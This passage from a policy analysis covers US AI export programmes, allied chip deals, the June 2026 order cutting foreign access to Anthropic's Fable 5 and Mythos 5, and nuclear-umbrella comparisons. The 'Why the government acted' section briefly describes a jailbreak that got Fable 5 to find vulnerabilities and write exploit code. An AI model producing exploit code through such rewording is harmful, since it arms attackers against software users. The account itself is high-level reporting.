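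The selection criteria also favour customers other than close allies. Commerce says a proposal will generally have a stronger case in a market where buyers are choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. That describes parts of Southeast Asia or the Gulf better than Japan or the Netherlands. Commerce can approve packages for any market, but a proposal for an ally that would never buy Chinese chips will generally have a weaker case.

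Companies submitted 78 applications by the 30 June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). Commerce had planned to decide within 60 days of finding an application complete, so the last decisions would have come in September. It announced its first choices on 16 November. This first group had 33 packages, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026).

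Salesforce, the business software company, leads one of the packages. It runs on Salesforce's own cloud architecture and offers AI agents that use models from Salesforce and other developers. The package meets the five-layer requirement, but it appears to give a foreign ministry access to a service without any chips or model weights of its own. The other packages may differ, since Commerce did not specify who must own the hardware.

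Governments that want only hardware may do better under the second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November. It covers "on-demand" consortia, which companies form for a specific export opportunity. The U.S. Department of Commerce requires these groups to supply only the layers that the deal needs. A Dutch or Korean agency could in principle ask for only a cluster of chips, with American officials helping to arrange the licence and finance, but it would still have to find a company with chips to sell.

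### Pax Silica

Alongside Commerce's programme, which is about selling, the State Department runs Pax Silica, an initiative to organise the AI supply chain among friendly governments, from critical minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres. According to ITIF (2026), a Washington technology think tank, seven countries signed Pax Silica's founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, and another document, the AI Opportunity Statement, had 35.

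The Netherlands was not among the first seven, but the EU joined later. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the European Commission describes the signature as a commitment to work with partners on AI and supply chain security, and says it will create opportunities for European business. Taiwan's position is less clear. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, one more than ITIF's total. The difference would make sense if Taiwan takes part without having signed.

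NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the full declaration, which is a statement of shared aims. Its signatories "affirm" a commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security, and "recall" President Trump's call for lasting economic alliances that spread trusted technology. This does not entitle South Korea to any number of chips or the United States to South Korean memory. Bean reports criticism that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but still thinks it is the best-placed grouping of its kind.

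As part of Pax Silica, the State Department launched a programme in August 2026 to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Faster trade helps countries that are waiting for servers, but it doesn't increase the total number of servers.

In November ten of the partners went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. The signatories are the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). Taiwan and the Netherlands are not among them. The signatories agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared task (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*,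 2026). They will set up five working groups and, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), impose no immediate trade restrictions.

The San Francisco text is mainly about what members should keep away from others. Washington has good reason to want this, since a chip that leaks from an allied data centre to China defeats the purpose of its export controls. But Singapore's experience suggests that members get little in return. Singapore signed both declarations and still became subject to a new licence requirement in the same month as the second.

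### Deals with individual governments

The United States has also signed technology agreements with individual governments. Those with its treaty allies are much vaguer than those with the Gulf states.

| Partner | Agreement | Chips the United States agreed to license | Terms and later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Technology Prosperity Deal, September 2025 | None stated | Washington suspended it in December 2025 |
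| Japan | Technology Prosperity Deal, October 2025 | None stated | Cooperation without legal force |
| South Korea | Technology Prosperity Deal, October 2025 | None stated | Cooperation without legal force |
| United Arab Emirates | AI partnership, May 2025 | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s or their equivalent for the state-linked company G42 (November 2025) | Security and reporting conditions |
| Saudi Arabia | AI partnership, November 2025 | The same amount for the state-owned company Humain | Security and reporting conditions |
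| Qatar | Partnership deal, November 2026 | Up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 | Two-thirds go to American operators |

The three Technology Prosperity Deals cover AI alongside fields such as quantum computing and fusion energy. They promise joint research, shared standards and, for Japan and South Korea, cooperation on exporting AI. The British agreement was to take effect only alongside progress on a wider trade deal. When the trade talks stalled over issues including food standards and Britain's tax on digital services, Washington suspended the technology deal as well, although Britain had not misused American technology. If Britain had relied on the agreement for its AI supply, that supply would have depended on settling trade disputes unrelated to AI.

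The numbers are missing partly because the United States trusts its allies. South Korea doesn't need a licence to buy AI chips, so the Commerce Department has nothing to authorise. Nvidia announced in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and leading companies, which is close to Qatar's total. But this was a company's sales plan, and the American government did not commit to fulfilling it. In the trade agreements of the same year, by contrast, the United States secured specific investment commitments of $550 billion from Japan and $350 billion from South Korea.

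Qatar has the most specific American promise, with a quantity, a recipient and an end date. According to *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce "has agreed to authorize" exports of up to 100,000 advanced chips to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. Qatar has about three million people and no mutual defence treaty with the United States. If the chips are current-generation, QAI's share alone would give it considerably more computing power than the cluster of 100,000 H100s that an ally might realistically aim for.

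Even so, the deal limits how many chips can go to Qatar without guaranteeing that any will arrive. Commerce could keep its word by approving every application, yet Nvidia might deliver nothing because other customers had bought the whole year's output. The department will also monitor Qatar's compliance with rules on physical security, remote access and customer vetting. American companies would run two-thirds of the chips, the same preference as in the November export rule. The promise expires in 2028, about when today's newest chips will start to fall behind.

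### Exports as strategy

Supporters of these programmes regard exports as a way to win the competition with China. The Commerce Department says the exports programme aims to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on adversaries' technology. A government that runs its hospitals and tax offices on American chips and models will find it costly to switch. Its payments help fund the next generation of American technology, and Chinese suppliers lose a customer whose business would have helped them improve. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued for exports as strategy in February 2026. Jacob Helberg, who leads Pax Silica at the State Department, says buyers also gain, because they get something better than they could build themselves.

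That last point is strong for most countries, because a country that refuses American systems on principle may end up with worse medicine and weaker cyber defences. But the argument depends on buyers being reluctant to switch later, which is what worries them. The more the strategy succeeds, the more Washington could demand in an unrelated dispute, and Britain has some experience of that kind of pressure.

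Chatham House has objected that the United States treats its allies as customers rather than partners. The rules of the exports programme largely support this objection. An allied company can take part as a subcontractor or local installer, or in exceptional cases as a national champion in its home market, but it can't lead a package or sell its own closed models abroad through the programme. This is a strange position for Taiwan and South Korea, since the American AI stack could not exist without their factories.

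Lawfare has identified a gap between what Washington sells and what governments hedging against American pressure want. A larger or cheaper American package does not make them safer from that pressure. CNAS has suggested including a sovereignty option in the American offer. The national champion clause is a small step in that direction, since it could put a domestic model on American hardware with official support, but the Secretary of Commerce still decides what counts as acceptable local control.

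Other critics share the programme's strategic aim but doubt that it is being met. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the administration should use the programme for economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The first designations give their worry some support. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it hardly needed American diplomats to find foreign customers. The programme's strategic value will depend on whether the other packages reach places where a Chinese supplier would otherwise have won.

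A production cap would undermine the reasoning on both sides. The exports programme assumes that American companies have technology to sell and need help finding buyers. But chips are already scarce, and a cap would keep them scarce by law. Allies would need access to a limited supply, which a programme for promoting sales cannot give them. Washington would also have less reason to court them, because every chip it sent abroad would be one fewer for an American company. The strategic case for exports might survive for countries that China could win over, but it would be weakest for the close allies whose consent the cap requires.

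### Does anyone have to keep supplying?

No current instrument obliges the United States to keep supplying an ally with chips, compute or models. The Diffusion Framework came closest to a standing preference for allies, but it is no longer in force. The exports programme disclaims any guarantee to its own participants and gives foreign buyers no rights. Pax Silica and the Technology Prosperity Deals only express intentions. In its agreement with Qatar, the Commerce Department does commit to issuing licences, but Qatar is not a treaty ally, and the agreement ends in 2028 and does not require anyone to deliver what is licensed.

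Allies are free to buy American chips and access to American models. That has been enough for Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands as long as they could pay and were on good terms with Washington. This freedom makes access to chips more secure than access to models, because a company that hosts a model can lose permission to serve foreigners overnight. The United States had never promised any ally continued access to a model, so the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models did not break a commitment.

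## What happened when Washington cut off foreign users in June 2026?

Anthropic was expanding foreign access to its best models ten days before the order. In April 2026 it had started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations its Claude Mythos Preview model to find security holes in their own software before attackers did. They found more than 10,000 serious ones. On 2 June Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect over 100 million people.

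On the same day, President Trump issued an executive order on AI security that invited developers to let the government test frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out a compulsory licence.

Anthropic released a newer model in two versions on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that American officials had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

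### Eighteen days

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, ordering it not to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. According to News Times (2026), the order required "individually-validated" licences, which the department grants case by case, and applied "until further notice". It covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, and presumably the British institute that had tested the safeguards.

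Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Access came back in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
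| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | US organisations on a Commerce Department list |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | The listed US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described these partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Similar organisations abroad had to wait, although Anthropic had announced its expansion to them less than four weeks earlier.

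Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign access to Mythos 5 took longer. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it was still working with the government to bring back its other Glasswing partners, American and international. So the company was still consulting Washington before adding foreign partners, even though it no longer needed a licence.

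OpenAI faced a similar restriction without any published order. It had shown GPT-5.6 to the government before release, and on 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes the company calling this a "short-term step" towards wider release. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the partners as government-approved. The administration later dropped this restriction too. A promise to allies that covered only export controls would not have helped them here, because the government limited the release through a request.

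### Why the government acted

Lutnick's first letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but gave Anthropic no details. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Axios, the administration held that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns.

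Anthropic disagreed with the order from the start. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier models. When it then tried the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. If those tests are right, the order denied Dutch and Japanese users an ability that a Chinese developer already had. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

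The company ran these tests on its own product, but outsiders had even less evidence for judging the government's case. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, which he said another part of the Commerce Department had carried out (S&P Global, 2026).

Officials also had a broader reason for caution. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, and Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people. Only safeguards keep those abilities from Fable's users, and Anthropic thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak that defeats them. The Amazon technique was far narrower, but a government that waited for a universal jailbreak before acting might be too late.

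The US government's dispute with Anthropic may have contributed to the cutoff. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted speculation that the government was targeting the company. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggest that the dispute was not the only reason. But if it was one reason, hospitals and banks in allied countries lost a service partly because an American company was in a dispute with its own government.

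### The law behind the letter

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department usually controls exports through public rules that apply to every company. According to Just Security, it has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before issuing a public rule. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler said they do not have to sign off on the letters, so Commerce can act quickly and alone.

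The letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other was a regulation that lets the Bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities provide some factual basis for finding such a risk, but it knows of no precedent for applying the regulation to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

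It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export, since the weights never leave the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider does not transfer the underlying technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Bureau power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the Bureau lacked that power. Lutnick's letter treated access itself as something the department could license, whereas even the AI Diffusion Framework had controlled only weights, which a buyer could copy and keep.

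Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's authority. Four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires, and what criteria he would use to restore access.

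These doubts about the law did not help users at the time. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening, as almost any company facing criminal penalties would. An ally can therefore lose access immediately under an order that a court might strike down a year later.

The department has kept the power it claimed. In the 30 June letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity, but the exact terms are secret, so an ally cannot tell what would count as a breach, even though one could end its users' access. Kessler told the House committee that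 companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### What users lost

The immediate damage was limited. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it. All of Anthropic's other models stayed online, so most users could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, and Glasswing partners could presumably keep using the older Mythos Preview.

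People who had started work with the new models lost more. Al Carns, a British MP who had just resigned as armed forces minister, said that British researchers had been studying the model, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it, according to *'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026). Axios reported that the loss had stunted allies' cyber defences. Cyber defence is hard to move to a weaker model because defenders want to find the flaws that an attacker with the best tools would find.

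Customers had little prospect of compensation. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. Spencer Fane explains that service contracts typically give customers credits for short outages and a right to terminate after very long ones, and the 18-day cutoff fell between the two. The firm now advises customers to write government action into their contracts and to have a substitute model ready. A substitute is fairly easy to arrange for a chatbot but much harder for a hospital system that staff have spent a year adapting to one model, so the same order could have done much more harm in 2027.

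### Allied reactions

French politicians from across the spectrum reacted within a day. Bruno Retailleau, a former interior minister and 2027 presidential candidate, said that a country that depends on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". Benjamin Haddad, the minister for Europe, said Europe could not settle for being a market for technology that others design and control. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), an official advisory note from 15 June, called the cutoff a further step towards making such cuts normal. In the Netherlands, the far-right leader Geert Wilders wrote that he wanted his Fable 5 back and called for faster work on Dutch models.

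President Macron called the American reaction "strictly nationalist" in some regards, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). The leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies that includes Japan, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. While there, Macron also tried to get access back, discussing options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. On the last day he said he expected progress in the coming weeks, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

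Lutnick was also in Evian, where he proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models. Arab News quotes a source in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* as saying that these partners could be countries or companies. An ally would much prefer that they be countries, since its government could then decide which of its hospitals or ministries should benefit. The exemptions of 26 June used a list of organisations, all apparently American. RUSI, a London defence think tank, reports in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the leaders' meeting with the AI companies did not address the June order and produced nothing conclusive.

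European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told the companies that it was in the "mutual interest" of both sides for Europeans to use the best models safely, according to The National (2026). Her technology spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said more bluntly that the case underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty. But the EU did not retaliate. It signed the Pax Silica declaration in late June, while the controls were still in force, and sent a delegation to Washington to plan regular talks on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. On 1 July, after Fable 5 became available again, Regnier said the Commission was still trying to get access to Mythos. According to Axios, he added that European legislation was not up for negotiation.

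Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that the United States should include its trusted partners when it designs such controls, so that they all apply similar standards and none has standards imposed on it. The June order covered UAE citizens like other foreigners, despite the country's AI partnership with Washington.

NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended. Before the summit, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Washington's power to decide which allies could use Mythos would be a concern there, although the official programme would barely mention it. European members wanted the model for cyber defence, but only a few countries, including the UK, had been able to evaluate it. NATO had no agreed way to share the model, even though several members now considered it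 part of defence.

### Since July

The government has continued to influence who gets new models, mostly in private. In July 2026, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* that officials had begun to decide which companies and organisations could use the latest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the White House gives approvals.

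The June executive order gave security officials until August to develop a classified test for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". By late July the wider framework for reviewing models was nearly final, but Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported continuing doubts about whether it was really voluntary. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a de facto licensing system. He also asks whether it stops American companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Without a published text, an ally that wants its own safety institute to test a model before release cannot check whether this is allowed.

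Washington did publish its November rule on remote access to chips. The rule also avoids the weak point of the June letter because it applies to the chips themselves, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and a chip that leaves the United States is plainly an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) discloses that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, so an ally that spent the summer cultivating the Commerce Department might have been dealing with the wrong officials.

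The trusted-partner idea from Evian does not appear to have led to any published agreement by December 2026. Allies still have no public rules for hosted models that are comparable to the rules for chips.

### A short mistake or a standing power?

There is a good case that the June cutoff was an aberration. Officials and Anthropic's staff met almost daily, Mythos 5 began to return after two weeks, and Fable 5 was back for everyone in under three weeks. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. The company had filed for a stock market listing and had a very large customer base, so it had strong reasons to settle quickly. The administration had also spent more than a year promoting American AI abroad, and the cutoff made that harder.

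It is less certain how far commercial pressure changed the government's mind. Lutnick's letters credited Anthropic's safeguards and commitments, which were substantial. The company trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it considered the technique harmless and the filter also blocks legitimate requests more often. It promised officials earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and computing power for government research. The order worked from the Commerce Department's point of view, so officials may be more willing to use one again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

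The reversal was also quick partly because Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans. Its American customers lost the models too, and many of the loudest complaints came from American companies and members of Congress. A company that could verify nationality would have kept its American customers online, leaving foreign users to rely mainly on their own governments to complain. The exemptions of 26 June came close to creating that situation for Mythos 5, and the foreign partners were still waiting for access in July.

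Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment conclude in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) that much of the world depends on the "whims" of the US government for frontier AI. They expect tighter restrictions if progress speeds up and the best models pull further ahead of cheap alternatives. This fits the evidence better than the idea that the cutoff was a one-off mistake. The two views are compatible, though, because one is about how long a cutoff is likely to last and the other is about whether Washington can order one at will. An ally that only rents a chatbot can tolerate an occasional two-week cutoff, but one that has accepted a production cap and given up the chance to build its own capacity has to worry about how a later president might use the same power in a more serious dispute.

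Washington did not stop chip shipments to allies in June or interfere with data centres abroad, so the episode provides little evidence about access to chips. The order would not have affected a government running an open-weight model on its own machines.

Future restrictions may also be harder to notice than a shutdown. Chicago Policy Review expects "capability tiering", in which the United States offers different countries different versions of the same system. A close ally might get a new model some months late, or with its cyber abilities removed, and a less trusted partner might get an even weaker version. The ally's users might not know what they were missing. Washington could keep a loosely worded promise of access to American models while withholding the ones that mattered most.

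## Does the comparison with the US nuclear umbrella hold?

The United States could cut off an ally's access to American AI in an evening. Its allies have accepted a similar risk since the early Cold War by relying on its promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Any president could have broken that promise in a crisis, yet most of those allies never built a bomb. If Japan and South Korea could trust the United States with their survival, perhaps they could trust it with their computing power too. But the nuclear promise needed much more than a verbal commitment to work, and several of the allies that now make AI hardware hedged against the United States breaking it.

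### A promise to risk one's own cities

Scholars call the nuclear umbrella extended deterrence because a state extends to its allies a threat it would otherwise make only to protect itself. Such a threat is hard to make credible. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that nobody doubts federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether American troops would defend France. Once Soviet missiles could reach the United States, saving Paris might have meant losing New York. A president could sincerely promise to defend an ally and still decide, when the time came, that doing so was too dangerous.

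The US nuclear guarantee has to convince both the enemy and the ally, and the enemy is easier to convince. Denis Healey, Britain's defence minister in the late 1960s, reckoned that 5 percent credibility was enough to deter the Russians but that reassuring the Europeans took 95 percent (quoted by Sukin in *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*). Simple arithmetic supports his figure for deterrence. If retaliation is 5 percent likely, an attack is worthwhile only when the prize is worth more than a nineteenth of what the attacker would lose in a nuclear war, and few conquests are worth that much.

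An access guarantee has to convince only the ally, because there is no enemy to deter. It must therefore meet Healey's higher standard, the 95 percent credibility he thought was needed to reassure allies, and even that may be too low. If access had a 95 percent chance of surviving each year, an ally would face about a 40 percent chance of at least one cutoff within ten years.

### How Washington made the promise more believable

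Schelling thought that a government makes such a promise believable by removing its own options for backing out. A general who burns the bridge behind his army doesn't have to persuade anyone that he won't retreat. Schelling's best-known example was West Berlin, where about 7,000 American soldiers had no hope of stopping the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die," he wrote, and he believed no president could have walked away after their deaths. Berlin also showed him the danger of loopholes. The Western powers had committed themselves firmly to their own sectors but only vaguely to the city as a whole, so when the Wall went up in 1961, they could decide they had no duty to knock it down.

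The commitment to West Germany went much further. The United States stationed nuclear weapons and hundreds of thousands of troops there, and gave West German soldiers physical access to some of the weapons under a NATO plan. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, calls this perhaps the strongest commitment the United States has ever made to an ally. American and allied officers also planned for war together, which gave allies some idea of what Washington would do and some influence over it.

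Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can back up a promise. They can tie their hands by ensuring that they would suffer for breaking it. A president who tells voters on television that the United States will defend South Korea, for instance, can expect them to punish a retreat. Leaders can also sink costs by spending money in advance, for example on mobilising troops, whether or not a war follows. Sunk costs show that a government cares about the outcome, but they give it no further reason to keep its word, because the money is gone either way.

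It is disputed whether the United States ever bound itself to defend its allies. Reiter (2025), in the introduction to a book on the subject, argues that governments avoid binding commitments because they want to be able to stay out of wars they don't want to fight. He finds flexible wording in every alliance treaty since 1945. The North Atlantic Treaty, for example, lets each member decide how much help to give. An access guarantee with loopholes would therefore be no weaker on paper than the alliances these countries already rely on.

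Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, also doubt Schelling's account of Berlin. Archives opened since he wrote contain no sign that Stalin or Khrushchev planned to invade the western half of the city, so the garrison had no attack to deter. They find better evidence in Korea, where the North held back in 1949, when a substantial American force was in the South, and invaded in 1950, when only a small one remained. They conclude that forces deter when they are large enough to affect the fighting, and that small ones add little deterrence.

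The same reasoning suggests that an ally should care most about how much AI hardware it physically holds, since a US president could abandon a small American-run cluster in Seoul without losing much.

### Did guarantees keep allies from building the bomb?

Researchers have tested this by comparing many countries over time. Most of these studies record whether a state explored, pursued, acquired or possessed nuclear weapons, according to Gartzke and Kroenig. Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined such statistical analysis with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that guarantees significantly reduce an ally's tendency to seek nuclear weapons. Narang found that allies with more precise and institutionalised nuclear alliances spend less on defence and are less likely to pursue a weapon, which suggests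 that a guarantee's exact terms matter.

Other studies find weaker effects. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018) cites one that found a nuclear protector made little difference to whether a country had a weapons programme at all, and another that found only a weak link between alliances and proliferation. The data are also poor. According to Lanoszka, standard datasets can include Indonesia because of its leaders' statements but omit West Germany and Japan, which worked on technology that can produce bomb material.

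More than half of the roughly thirty states that have considered nuclear weapons since 1945 were aligned with the United States. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy 2015) finds that twelve of 27 American clients explored or pursued them during the Cold War. These counts can make the US umbrella look less effective than it may have been, because Washington mostly protected countries in danger, which were the most likely to want a bomb. A fair test would compare these countries with equally threatened ones that had no protector. Most of the allies that showed interest never built a weapon, though Britain and France did.

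A chip cap would need the consent of Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. In *In the Shadow of the Umbrella*, Ladha (2017) found that the first three each went some way towards the bomb despite an American guarantee. The Netherlands enriches uranium, but Lanoszka treats its programme as benign. The table summarises Ladha's account of Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and West Germany.

| Ally | What made it doubt the guarantee | How it hedged | What restrained it |
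|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Press reports in the 1950s of large American troop cuts | Joined a short-lived weapons project with France and Italy | Disputed: American threats or its own domestic politics |
| Japan | China's 1964 nuclear test and American setbacks in Vietnam | Gave national priority to uranium centrifuges | Domestic politics and an acceptable inspection agreement |
| South Korea | American troop withdrawals from 1970 | Began a secret weapons programme | American pressure, though violations of inspection rules continued into the early 1980s |
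| Taiwan | Washington's rapprochement with China | Ran a weapons programme | American pressure, which it often evaded |

Allies mostly reacted to changes in American troops and diplomacy, while the nuclear promise stayed the same. In 1977, when President Carter was planning to withdraw American ground troops from South Korea, a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that Washington could prevent a South Korean bomb by giving the country the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. The ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had that protection, with American nuclear weapons on its soil.

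Gerzhoy offers a rival explanation for why allies gave up seeking nuclear weapons. He argues that a threatened ally can never be sure its protector will stay loyal, so it will want a bomb however strong the promise of protection. From his study of West Germany between 1954 and 1969, he concludes that the country backed down because the United States threatened to withdraw its protection and promised to continue it if West Germany complied. He expects such threats to work only on allies that depend heavily on their protector's forces.

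Miller finds the German evidence convincing but asks how much reassurance has to accompany the threat. Bonn wavered again when the Johnson administration dropped its plan for a jointly controlled NATO nuclear force. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) is closer to the traditional view that weak states decide they need the bomb when they lack an ironclad guarantee. Miller objects that West Germany had about as strong a guarantee as any country could get but was still interested. Lanoszka doubts that threats decided the German case, since threatening to abandon an ally should make it want a bomb more. He thinks economic and technological dependence gives a protector its best leverage, as it did over South Korea.

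These findings can be reconciled. Guarantees backed by large forces probably made allies less likely to start a nuclear weapons programme, but Washington often had to apply pressure once one had begun. This history of pressure is a problem for an access guarantee, which would make an ally more dependent on American technology. Washington could use the same supply of chips to compensate Seoul for accepting a cap and to punish it for exceeding one.

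An ally that believes a guarantee may still want weapons of its own. In 2021 Sukin asked 1,233 people in Britain to imagine a Russian attack on a NATO country, and varied what she told them about the likely American response. Support for further investment in British nuclear weapons was 36 percent among those told that American nuclear retaliation was likely, 33 percent among those told it was unlikely, and 30 percent among those told that a non-nuclear response was likely. Sukin thinks people fear that an eager protector will drag them into a nuclear war, and want their own weapons for leverage over it. A credible promise did not reduce demand for national weapons in this sample, but the differences are small and Britain already has nuclear weapons, so I would not infer much about Japan from the result.

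Dalton (2026) describes renewed talk in Washington, Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw of "friendly" proliferation, the idea that some allies might be better off with their own nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* attributes South Korea's interest mainly to North Korea's arsenal, but also to lingering doubts about American protection, which a 2023 joint declaration with Washington eased but did not end.

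### How others have applied nuclear history to AI

Writers on AI have mostly borrowed from other parts of nuclear history. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* takes the Non-Proliferation Treaty as its model. That treaty allows exports of nuclear material only to countries that accept inspections, and Belfield would similarly reserve the most advanced chips for countries that meet international safety standards. He compares training a model to enriching uranium, and thinks chips may be easier to control than nuclear goods because many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59. His scheme is closer to an access guarantee than the umbrella is, because members receive goods as well as protection.

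*How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) starts with the example of Japan, which has a large civilian nuclear industry and a stock of plutonium but no bomb. It proposes that Europe have "AI latency", the ability to build a good-enough model quickly if it loses access to the best ones. Participating countries would agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, in an equivalent of NATO's Article 5. Europeans would make this promise to each other, and it would apply when American supply fails.

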